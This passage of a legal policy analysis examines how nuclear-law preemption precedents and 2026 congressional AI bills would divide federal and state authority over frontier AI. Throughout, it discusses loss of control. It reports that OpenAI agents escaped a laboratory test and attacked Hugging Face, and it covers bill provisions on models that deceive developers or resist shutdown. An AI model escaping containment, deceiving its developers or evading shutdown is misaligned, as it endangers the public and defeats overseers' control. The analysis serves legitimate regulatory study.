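Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first reactor in 1942, as part of the project that built the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept the technology a government monopoly. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment it existed, no matter who produced it, unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

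Congress ended the government's monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies build, own and operate reactors under federal licenses. Only the Atomic Energy Commission could license anyone to possess, use or transfer nuclear materials. The Supreme Court later described the commission's main concerns in licensing as "national security, public health, and safety". Because one federal agency handled all three, nobody had to decide whether radiation was a security matter or a safety matter.

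The states kept their usual control over electricity, including whether a region needed a new plant and what customers would pay. In 1959 Congress also let states whose programs were compatible with the federal one take over regulation of some nuclear materials, in quantities too small to form a critical mass. Reactors stayed under federal control. The commission had told Congress that states were unlikely to be ready for such complex technical questions in the foreseeable future. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

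### California's moratorium

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Utilities were keeping used fuel in pools designed for short-term storage, and a plant whose pool filled up might have to shut down. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium.

The Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium without dissent in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from a few powers that Congress had expressly given the states. A moratorium based on safety would therefore have failed. But California maintained that its concern was financial, because utilities might invest in plants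 they later had to close.

The utilities replied that the law had grown out of a ballot measure that cited harm to the state's land and people. White declined to look for California's real motive. He wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that the state could have blocked each plant on economic grounds anyway.

This reverses the usual effect of calling a law a safety measure. Under the general presumption against preemption, a state strengthens its case by showing that its law protects health and safety, but California won because its law had a different purpose. Congress had put nuclear safety under federal control, as it had the safety of car brakes and airbags, but through a detailed licensing statute.

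### The Silkwood verdict

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium fuel plant near Crescent, Oklahoma. On three days in November 1974, monitors detected plutonium contamination on her. A company team then found more in her apartment, and many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died in an unrelated car accident on November 13.

Her father sued under Oklahoma law. Kerr-McGee agreed that the plutonium came from its plant but alleged that she had taken it to embarrass the company. The jury rejected that allegation, though it made no specific finding about how the contamination happened. Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

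A federal appeals court threw out the punitive damages, reasoning that punishing a company for how it handles radiation intrudes on federal regulation as much as a state statute would. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). White, again writing for the majority, noted that Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation and found it hard to believe that Congress had silently taken away their state remedies. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect nuclear companies from ruinous lawsuits, it assumed that state law would govern those suits. Because punitive damages were a traditional part of state law, Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them, and it failed to do so.

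As a result, an Oklahoma jury could punish the company for unsafe conduct at the plant, even though the state's legislature could not have set a safety rule for it. The trial judge had told the jurors that federal standards did not bind them. White acknowledged the "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and state verdicts, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, accepted that the family could recover compensation under state law but objected to the punitive damages because their purpose is to change how a company operates. He argued that a company can pay for the injuries it causes and keep following federal standards, but if juries keep punishing it for following those standards, it will eventually have to adopt the juries' standards instead. The punitive award was 100 times the largest fine the NRC could impose for a single violation.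 Blackmun also thought it made no sense for jurors to penalize conduct in a field that Congress had considered too complicated for state experts. Justice Lewis Powell added that lay jurors could not understand such advanced technology.

The dissenters' objection has force, but they would have allowed ordinary compensation, which, as White pointed out, also pressures a company to change. The family never collected the $10 million, because Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

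*Silkwood* is evidence that a technology's connection to national security does not by itself keep state-law claims from reaching a jury. Plutonium is a bomb material, and the company held it under a federal license. If Congress passed a frontier AI statute that did not mention lawsuits, victims of an escaped model could cite the ruling to argue that the statute did not preempt their state claims.

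### Where the federal field ends

Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that her coworkers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did not address her complaints, she left contamination on a table and marked it with red tape. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, and she eventually lost her job. She missed the deadline for a federal whistleblower complaint, so she sued for emotional distress under state law.

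In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a unanimous Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Blackmun, writing for the Court this time, said that a state law does not enter the federal field just because it remotely affects a nuclear plant, as minimum-wage laws do. The state law must have a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* combines this rule with the California case into a test of purpose and effect, under which federal law displaces a state law that is grounded in radiation safety or has that kind of effect.

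In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine uranium in Virginia challenged the state's ban on uranium mining. The federal government supported the company, arguing that the ban was a pretext for regulating the radiation hazards of processing the ore and storing the waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, six to three. According to the official summary, both groups of justices in the majority relied on the fact that the Atomic Energy Act does not regulate uranium mining on private land; the NRC's authority begins only after the uranium has left the ground.

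Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, also warned judges against searching for legislators' hidden motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought this went further than the case required. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concludes that the role a state's purpose should play remains unsettled.

The mining case suggests that states can regulate any stage of a dangerous activity that the federal statute does not cover. If Congress regulated only the release of frontier models, for example, a state could argue that it was still free to regulate laboratory tests like the ones OpenAI's agents escaped from.

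### Insurance and the cap on liability

After 1954, companies worried that one accident could bankrupt them. The original Price-Anderson Act required up to $60 million of private insurance, added $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total. Congress has since moved most of the cost to the industry. For today's large commercial reactors, the money would come from these sources:

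| Source | Who pays | Most available for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount |

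The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. Since every owner pays for a severe accident at any plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others operate. Primary insurance costs much less, averaging about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

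In return for the cap, companies must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release, including that they were not at fault. Supporters say this pays victims more reliably and perhaps sooner than ordinary litigation. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The largest American test so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

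In 1988 Congress created a federal claim for nuclear accidents but told judges to take the rules of liability from the law of the state where the accident happened, unless those rules conflict with Price-Anderson. It also barred punitive damages where the federal government would have to pay them, a problem Blackmun had raised in his dissent.

In practice, state law has had less influence than this suggests. *Rethinking Nuclear Liability in the Age of Small Modular Reactors* (Klesmith, 2026) criticizes the many courts that have rigidly held that the Price-Anderson Act preempts state tort standards. If a court treats federal radiation limits as the only standard of care, a company that stays within them is not negligent, even if a state jury would have found otherwise. In 2024 the federal appeals court in St. Louis rejected that approach in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter*. The disagreement suggests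 that a savings clause for AI lawsuits should state whether following federal rules is a complete defense. Otherwise courts could decide that it is, which would leave the right to sue with little effect.

At the government's own nuclear sites, Price-Anderson lets the Department of Energy cover a contractor's entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so taxpayers would pay instead of the industry. Congress could do something similar for AI by paying for accidents in tests that a security agency ordered and leaving developers to pay for accidents in their own tests.

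### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases all interpret a federal licensing statute, and frontier AI has none. They are good evidence that Congress could put AI safety under federal control, but not that the Constitution already does. The National Interest (2025) argues from the 1954 act that a country facing a great-power rival needs centralized, clear regulation of a disruptive technology. The act did centralize safety regulation, but it also gave a federal agency the power to refuse a license.

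The White House's March 2026 framework would limit state legislatures and preserve ordinary lawsuits, much as nuclear law does, but it has no counterpart to the NRC. The NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*. They think the case for federal regulation of AI is strongest for model development, but they also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a common criticism of the NRC. Nuclear power is therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who wants preemption to speed up AI.

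One part of the atomic energy law might already apply to AI. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers how the 1954 act could affect a model that works out how to build a nuclear weapon, and what this might mean for state AI laws. But this part of the law concerns dangerous information, and a model can escape its developer's control without having any information about weapons.

A reactor also stays in one place, which makes several parts of nuclear law hard to apply to AI. Judges can usually tell which state's law governs a reactor accident, but they would have more difficulty if a model escaped from a laboratory in California, damaged a hospital in Ohio and copied itself to servers in Ireland. Nuclear material is also easier to track. At Silkwood's trial, a company witness conceded that more plutonium was missing than regulations allowed, and the records put the shortfall at 4.4 kilograms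 out of 842. A developer cannot count copies of an escaped model this way, because copying leaves the original in place.

The comparison with nuclear power works better before an AI system escapes human control. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they need large data centers to do it, so federal inspectors could realistically visit all of them. States would keep some influence even if Congress occupied the whole field of AI safety. California refused reactors for economic reasons, and a state could probably refuse a data center on similar grounds, such as its demand for electricity. But the developer could then train the same model in another state.

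Insurance transfers less well to AI, although several writers recommend it. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* propose schemes modeled on nuclear power's. With only five developers in the pool, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners provide. Even the full nuclear cap would cover less than 1% of the $2 trillion loss used earlier to illustrate the liability gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers successfully price the nuclear risk they bear, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses.

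An insurance scheme would also need a clear trigger. The NRC uses radiation levels outside the plant, among other criteria, to decide whether a severe release has occurred. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and existing definitions of loss of control differ on whether it depends on harm or on the chance of recovery.

The 1959 compromise may be more useful for AI than the insurance scheme. Congress kept the most dangerous materials under federal control and let willing states regulate smaller quantities under compatible rules. It could do the same for AI by giving a federal agency sole authority over the most capable models and letting states supervise the rest. The threshold would be hard to choose because nobody can calculate how capable a model must be before its developer could lose control of it, whereas physicists can calculate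 how much plutonium forms a critical mass.

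## How proposals in Congress classify loss of control

Congress divided authority over nuclear materials partly by quantity, and its members now propose other ways to divide authority over AI. The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It would put the development of AI models under federal rules and leave their use largely to the states. On July 23 the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers only frontier models.

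Three more proposals come from the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has circulated a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and the AI LEAD Act with Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat.

| Proposal | How loss of control appears | Federal body in charge | State laws that fall |
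|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | As a catastrophic risk and as an incident that developers must report | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with a separate entry for models that deceive their developer | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | New obligations on developers in certain areas of catastrophic risk |
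| Blackburn's draft | Through a general duty to manage catastrophic risk | Department of Homeland Security | Laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk |
| Risk Evaluation Act | As a scenario that federal testers look for | Department of Energy | None expressly |
| AI LEAD Act | Not by name, but a victim could sue if a defective system caused harm | None, because courts would apply it | Only laws that conflict with it |

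Most of these proposals leave room for tort claims. The Great American AI Act and Blackburn's draft expressly preserve judge-made common law. The Risk Evaluation Act does not restrict lawsuits, and the AI LEAD Act would add a federal product liability claim. A bar on new state "obligations", like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could block victims' lawsuits unless the statute clearly exempts such suits, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel* that a verdict can count as a state requirement.

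None of the five would put the military or an intelligence agency in charge.

### Loss of control in the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies much of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for casualties and property damage. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* shortens the list to cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons and loss of control.

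The states use the same list, so it is weak evidence of whether the sponsors regard loss of control as a security matter. Their choice of standard and agency is better evidence. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until its model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Many judges use a similar test for defective products, weighing a design's usefulness against its dangers. CAISI would administer the rules, and its annual funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million. One of its purposes would be to "measure and mitigate national security risks", and the commerce secretary would consult the Defense Department in setting it up. But its main regulatory work would be that of a safety agency.

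The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is much simpler than California's. It covers theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, failure of the measures meant to reduce a model's risks, and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls the July attack on Hugging Face a textbook case under this definition. The draft does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because it could shut down its agents at any time. But the clear failure of its safeguards would have been enough to require a report.

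The report would have been due 15 days after OpenAI discovered what had happened, and it would have been confidential. The draft would not have required the company to stop using either model. As the Canary Institute points out in its post, the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than the draft would have required the company to publish.

The reporting duty also has a gap, because it applies only to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The post gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has raised over $3 billion but has little or nothing to sell. It could lose control of a frontier model without having to report it to the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws have no revenue threshold for their basic category of frontier developer. If the draft displaced those laws, such a company would have fewer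 duties than it has now.

### Licensed auditors and state attorneys general

The Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditors would examine each company twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. They would check whether the company follows its safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. They would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to law enforcement.

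The consequences of a bad audit are less clear. Bullock, who considers this the best federal framework so far, notes that CAISI could penalize a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office has indicated it may fix this. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, a year of fines for one violation would cost a company with $30 billion in revenue about 1% of that revenue.

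Auditors would be immune from tort suits over models they had audited, except in cases of willful misconduct, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains. In the water-plant example, the poisoned residents could still sue the developer, but not an auditor who had carelessly approved its containment plan.

States would lose the power to write rules for model development, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones. They could request the incident and audit reports and sue developers under the federal act for the same fines and court orders as the Justice Department, which would take the lead if both sued. Trahan's office compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argues that it keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Giving states this role suggests that the act does not treat loss of control as exclusively a defense matter.

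### What section 121 would take from the states

Section 121 would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available to someone outside the company, other than for testing or further development. The bar would last three years and cover every AI model, including those too small for the federal rules.

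Trahan's office distinguishes state laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would "preempt". The frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois belong to the first group because the draft contains similar duties. The second group includes a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The public would therefore keep some of the protections, but a state would lose its own statute either way.

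Commentators disagree about how many other laws would be preempted. Bullock expects courts to judge a law by its effect, whatever its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Only the federal government could regulate slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban effectively regulated them. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

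*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Only a few companies train the most advanced models, while hundreds of thousands of people and firms build applications on them. A chatbot company can usually protect children with filters, parental controls and human review, none of which changes the model. This is a good answer for chatbots, but it offers little help to states that want to prevent loss of control, because a rule about how a laboratory contains a model during testing concerns the model itself. Both sides agree that section 121 would reach the existing frontier safety laws.

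A company can also use a model internally for years without releasing it. Since deployment must involve someone outside the company, everything the company does with that model might count as development. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of the July attack, so under section 121 a state could not have written a specific rule for it at any stage.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already on sale. The draft preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, and it defines a model by its weights. If OpenAI had removed only external safeguards and left the weights unchanged, a state could argue that the model in the test was the one OpenAI had already deployed. A state containment rule might then have applied to Sol but not to the research model, even though both ran in the same series of tests.

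Another problem, according to the Canary Institute's post, is that the draft has no clause voiding its other parts if a court strikes one down. If a company persuaded a court that the duty to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, the court might still leave section 121 in force. Section 121 would then bar states from regulating model development even though the federal duties that justified the bar were gone. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence linking the sections.

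### Four state measures under section 121

Suppose the state where the water plant is located wanted to prevent another escape and make developers pay for the damage. It might rely on these four measures:

| State measure | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requiring developers to keep unreleased models off the internet during hacking tests | Falls | It specifically regulates testing before deployment |
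| A statute requiring companies that offer AI agents to let users stop them at once | Stands | It regulates a product after deployment |
| The residents' negligence suit over a model that escaped during testing | Stands | The draft preserves common-law remedies |
| A new statute making developers strictly liable for harm done by escaped AI models | Doubtful | It singles out AI models but does not tell developers how to build or test them |

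The containment rule would be the easiest for a developer to defeat. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the draft would prevent states from requiring tests before release. A rule about how to run those tests is just as clearly a rule about development. The state could not save the rule by banning the sale of models tested on connected computers, because that ban would closely resemble the meat law in *Harris*.

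The rule for released agents should survive because a company can build a stop button into the software around its model. If the state instead required that an agent never try to avoid being shut down, that stricter rule could be vulnerable under Bullock's reading, because the developer might have to retrain the model to comply.

The negligence suit is better protected from preemption. Negligence law applies to everyone, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office confirms that section 121 does not preempt common-law remedies. A developer could still cite *Geier*, the airbag case, in which a similar clause did not save a lawsuit that conflicted with a deliberate choice by federal regulators. But the draft leaves each developer to write its own safety plan, so the verdict would not contradict any federal choice about containment. That could change if the Commerce Department later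 issued detailed rules on testing.

The state legislature therefore could not order a developer to disconnect its test computers, but a jury could find the developer negligent for leaving them connected and make it pay millions of dollars. The Supreme Court accepted a similar result in *Silkwood*, which let a jury punish the operator of a plutonium plant even though the state could not regulate the plant's safety.

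This arrangement makes some sense, because a jury decides only one proven injury at a time, but it fits badly with the aim of uniform rules. Juries in different states could disagree about what careful testing requires, and a developer would learn the answer only after an accident. The state would also have no specific way to prevent the first accident, a serious weakness for a hazard that could do more damage than any company can pay for.

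The strict liability statute is the hardest of the four. The developer would argue that the law isn't generally applicable, because it names AI models, and isn't a common-law remedy, because a legislature wrote it. It would add that heavy damages change how companies test. The state would answer that regulating an activity means setting rules for it, and that its statute only decides who pays. Courts have often treated liability as a form of regulation, so the developer probably has the better argument when a model escapes during testing. When a model escapes after release, the exception for deployment should protect the statute.

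Even if the state legislature could not single out AI developers for strict liability, the state supreme court could make them strictly liable under the common law by ruling that testing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Section 121 would not affect that ruling. The legislature could also try a general law imposing strict liability on anyone whose software breaks into another person's computer. That law would not mention AI models, but it would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies, which would surely oppose it.

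### Is release the right place to divide authority?

Supporters of the draft Great American AI Act argue that a model is the same product everywhere, while people use it differently in each state. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the draft, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that it sets a national standard for how companies develop models and lets states keep protecting children. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that frontier development raises national security concerns, whereas the harms from using AI often fall on consumers, whom states have traditionally protected.

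The Cato Institute compares the division to the one for cars, where federal rules cover manufacturing and states regulate driving. Its support is qualified because it expects companies to follow the strictest large state's deployment rules everywhere, so one state could still set a national standard.

The comparison with cars works less well for loss of control. Cars usually injure people on the road, where states have authority, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped before release. Starting state authority at release leaves states in charge of many consumer harms but excludes them from the stage at which the best-documented escape began.

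The line between development and release is also unstable because, as American Action Forum points out, developers keep changing their models after release. The draft defines a model by its weights, so a developer could argue that every retrained version is a new model that remains in development until the company releases it. A state that ordered a company to retrain a dangerous agent would probably face that argument.

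Critics mostly object to what states would lose. Roll Call (2026) quoted Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the draft would turn the present floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

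Steinhauser's standard is useful to apply to containment. Section 121 would stop states from requiring containment, and the draft would require it only as far as a developer promised it in its own plan. But the three state frontier acts also rely mainly on disclosure, and none of them tells developers how to isolate a test, so the states would lose little existing protection against escapes. However, they could not add more for three years, during which models are likely to become much more capable.

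The federal duties on transparency and audits would expire after the same three years. Trahan's office argues that the expiry would force Congress to revisit the subject. The Cato Institute worries that Congress would create a complicated system and then let it collapse. For the states, a shared expiry date is at least safer than a permanent bar combined with temporary federal duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

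In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the same project. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the short entry for loss of control, which still doesn't require an injury. It also restores an entry that was in the state laws but not in the June draft, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The definition of catastrophic risk now expressly includes risk from developing and storing a model, so it clearly applies to an escape from a laboratory.

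The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest has no revenue threshold, so a company like Safe Superintelligence would count as a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. Developers in the middle tier have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would publish safety plans and hire outside auditors every year. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and only companies in that tier would need the deeper assessments by licensed organizations.

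A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans. The work is closer to a product-safety regulator's, despite the word "security" in the title, and the office would be in the department that already houses CAISI.

The largest change from the June draft is a power to intervene. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Because a model evading control is one kind of catastrophic risk, the secretary could act before such a model had hurt anyone, if the expected harm was large enough. In June the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls to stop access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

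The bill's wording also shows that its drafters rely on Congress's constitutional power over commerce. It repeatedly mentions "interstate or foreign commerce", even in the definition of a foundation model. Drafters often add such phrases because the Supreme Court noted their absence when it struck down the gun law in *Lopez*. Under the commerce power, Congress could regulate loss of control without having to show that it is a matter of national defense.

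LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Canary Institute reported in July that the House Science Committee had approved a more modest Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, by a vote of 29–0. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a statutory basis and $20 million a year but no power to make or enforce rules. It would also let developers report dangerous incidents in confidence.

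### The Senate proposals

Blackburn's draft divides authority by subject instead of by stage. It would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, whether the risk arises in a laboratory or after release. It would displace the containment rule in the example, as section 121 would. If the state had aimed its rule for released agents at catastrophes, the draft would be more likely than section 121 to displace that rule too, because it has no general exception for deployment. The residents' negligence suit could still proceed, because the draft would keep generally applicable law and the common law.

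Her draft would have developers report on their safety measures to the Department of Homeland Security. That is a more security-minded choice than the Department of Commerce, though Homeland Security also includes FEMA, which responds to floods and hurricanes.

The two bills that Hawley introduced in 2025 start from different ideas of what AI is. The Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites the bill as evidence of lawmakers' growing interest in loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad and includes systems that act against their operators' instructions, pursue goals their designers did not intend, or undermine attempts to shut them down. The July agents would easily meet this definition, but so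 might a harmless chatbot that ignores an instruction. The Department of Energy has experience with secret and dangerous technology because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but it also sets efficiency standards for refrigerators, so the choice of department doesn't settle whether Hawley and Blumenthal see AI as a weapon or a product.

The AI LEAD Act classifies AI systems as products. Victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer in federal court over a careless design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would answer whether AI systems are products, a question that divided judges after *Garcia*, the Character.AI case. It would help less when a model escapes before release, because a court would still have to decide what counts as a defect in an unfinished system.

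Hawley's support for both bills is consistent, because federal officials would test a system before its release and courts would compensate people it later injured. Drug companies similarly need federal approval and can still face lawsuits. Neither bill would bar stricter state rules, so all four measures in the example could coexist unless a court found that the strict liability statute conflicted with the federal product claim.

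### Letting stronger state laws stand

Congress could instead let more protective state laws remain in force, as Hawley's two bills would. Federal law would then set a minimum. A state could require developers to disconnect their test computers, since that would be stricter than making them publish a plan.

Judges would sometimes struggle to decide which law is more protective. A state might require a developer to tell the public within 24 hours that a model had escaped through an unknown software flaw. The warning would help people defend their computers, but it could alert criminals to the flaw before anyone had fixed it. Congress could reduce such disputes by letting a federal agency rule on them, although an agency hostile to state regulation could then strike down laws it disliked.

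A federal minimum would also give up most of the uniformity that attracted Republicans to the June draft. Bullock recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan's agreement to it was her main concession. The House Democratic commission that opposed the draft has been preparing its own framework for 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

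## State and federal legal action after the 2026 incidents

Congress had passed none of these bills when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so anyone who wanted to respond had to use existing law. Most chose laws that protect the public from careless or dishonest businesses.

| Action | Legal basis | What it seeks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general, August | The duty to keep evidence when a lawsuit is likely | Preservation of OpenAI's records | No joint lawsuit reported |
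| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, public since October | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony from AI companies | Under way |
| Nonprofits' suit, November 12 | California's Unfair Competition Law | A court order against further frontier development | No ruling reported |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 16 | The same law, and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties and profits | No ruling reported |
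| Arizona's investigation | State criminal law | Possible charges | No charges reported |

### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In their letter, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. Such a request is not a court order, but a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant records, and receiving the letter makes it hard to claim that a lawsuit was unexpected. If the company destroys records anyway, a judge can penalize it, for instance by letting jurors assume that the records were damaging. The records are especially important in this case because no person planned the attack, so nobody can testify about why it happened.

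Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, treated the attack as a matter of public safety when he joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI. He warned of the consequences when companies release powerful AI systems without enough safeguards. His office's announcement also said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the model escaped during a test. The error matters legally because much of consumer-protection law assumes that a company has offered something to the public.

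The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its own inquiry over the summer. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

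The commission would probably find deception easier to prove than unfairness. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models in secure isolation, the commission would not have to show that an agent hurt anyone. To prove unfairness, it would have to show substantial injury to consumers, as Florida does under its own act. The closest precedent is probably *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let the commission sue a hotel chain for weak security after hackers stole guests' card details. The commission would have to extend that reasoning, because Wyndham failed to protect its own customers, while OpenAI failed to protect strangers from its own software.

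The commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban. It usually settles security cases with a 20-year order that requires regular outside assessments. Such an order against a frontier developer would work much like a federal safety rule for that one company, and it wouldn't require a new statute.

The FTC inquiry is evidence that federal involvement doesn't make loss of control a defense matter. After the July attack, the federal agency known to have demanded documents was the FTC, which polices false advertising. But subpoenas don't establish a violation, and the inquiry also covers privacy, so it shouldn't be read as a considered federal position on escaped models. It also doesn't displace state enforcement. The FTC and state attorneys general often pursue the same company, although in July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law preempts some state AI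 statutes.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) states their aim in its title.

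Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. They recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A Google DeepMind paper mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs accept these warnings as true. They argue that the companies do not understand their own systems and have no reliable way to control them, yet keep making them more capable.

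These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but weaker evidence that they broke a law, which a claim of an unlawful business practice requires. The plaintiffs also cite real intrusions, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. They describe frontier systems as "already autonomously breaking the law", but a computer program can't commit a crime, so they would have to show that a company broke the law through its agent or that building such systems is unfair in itself.

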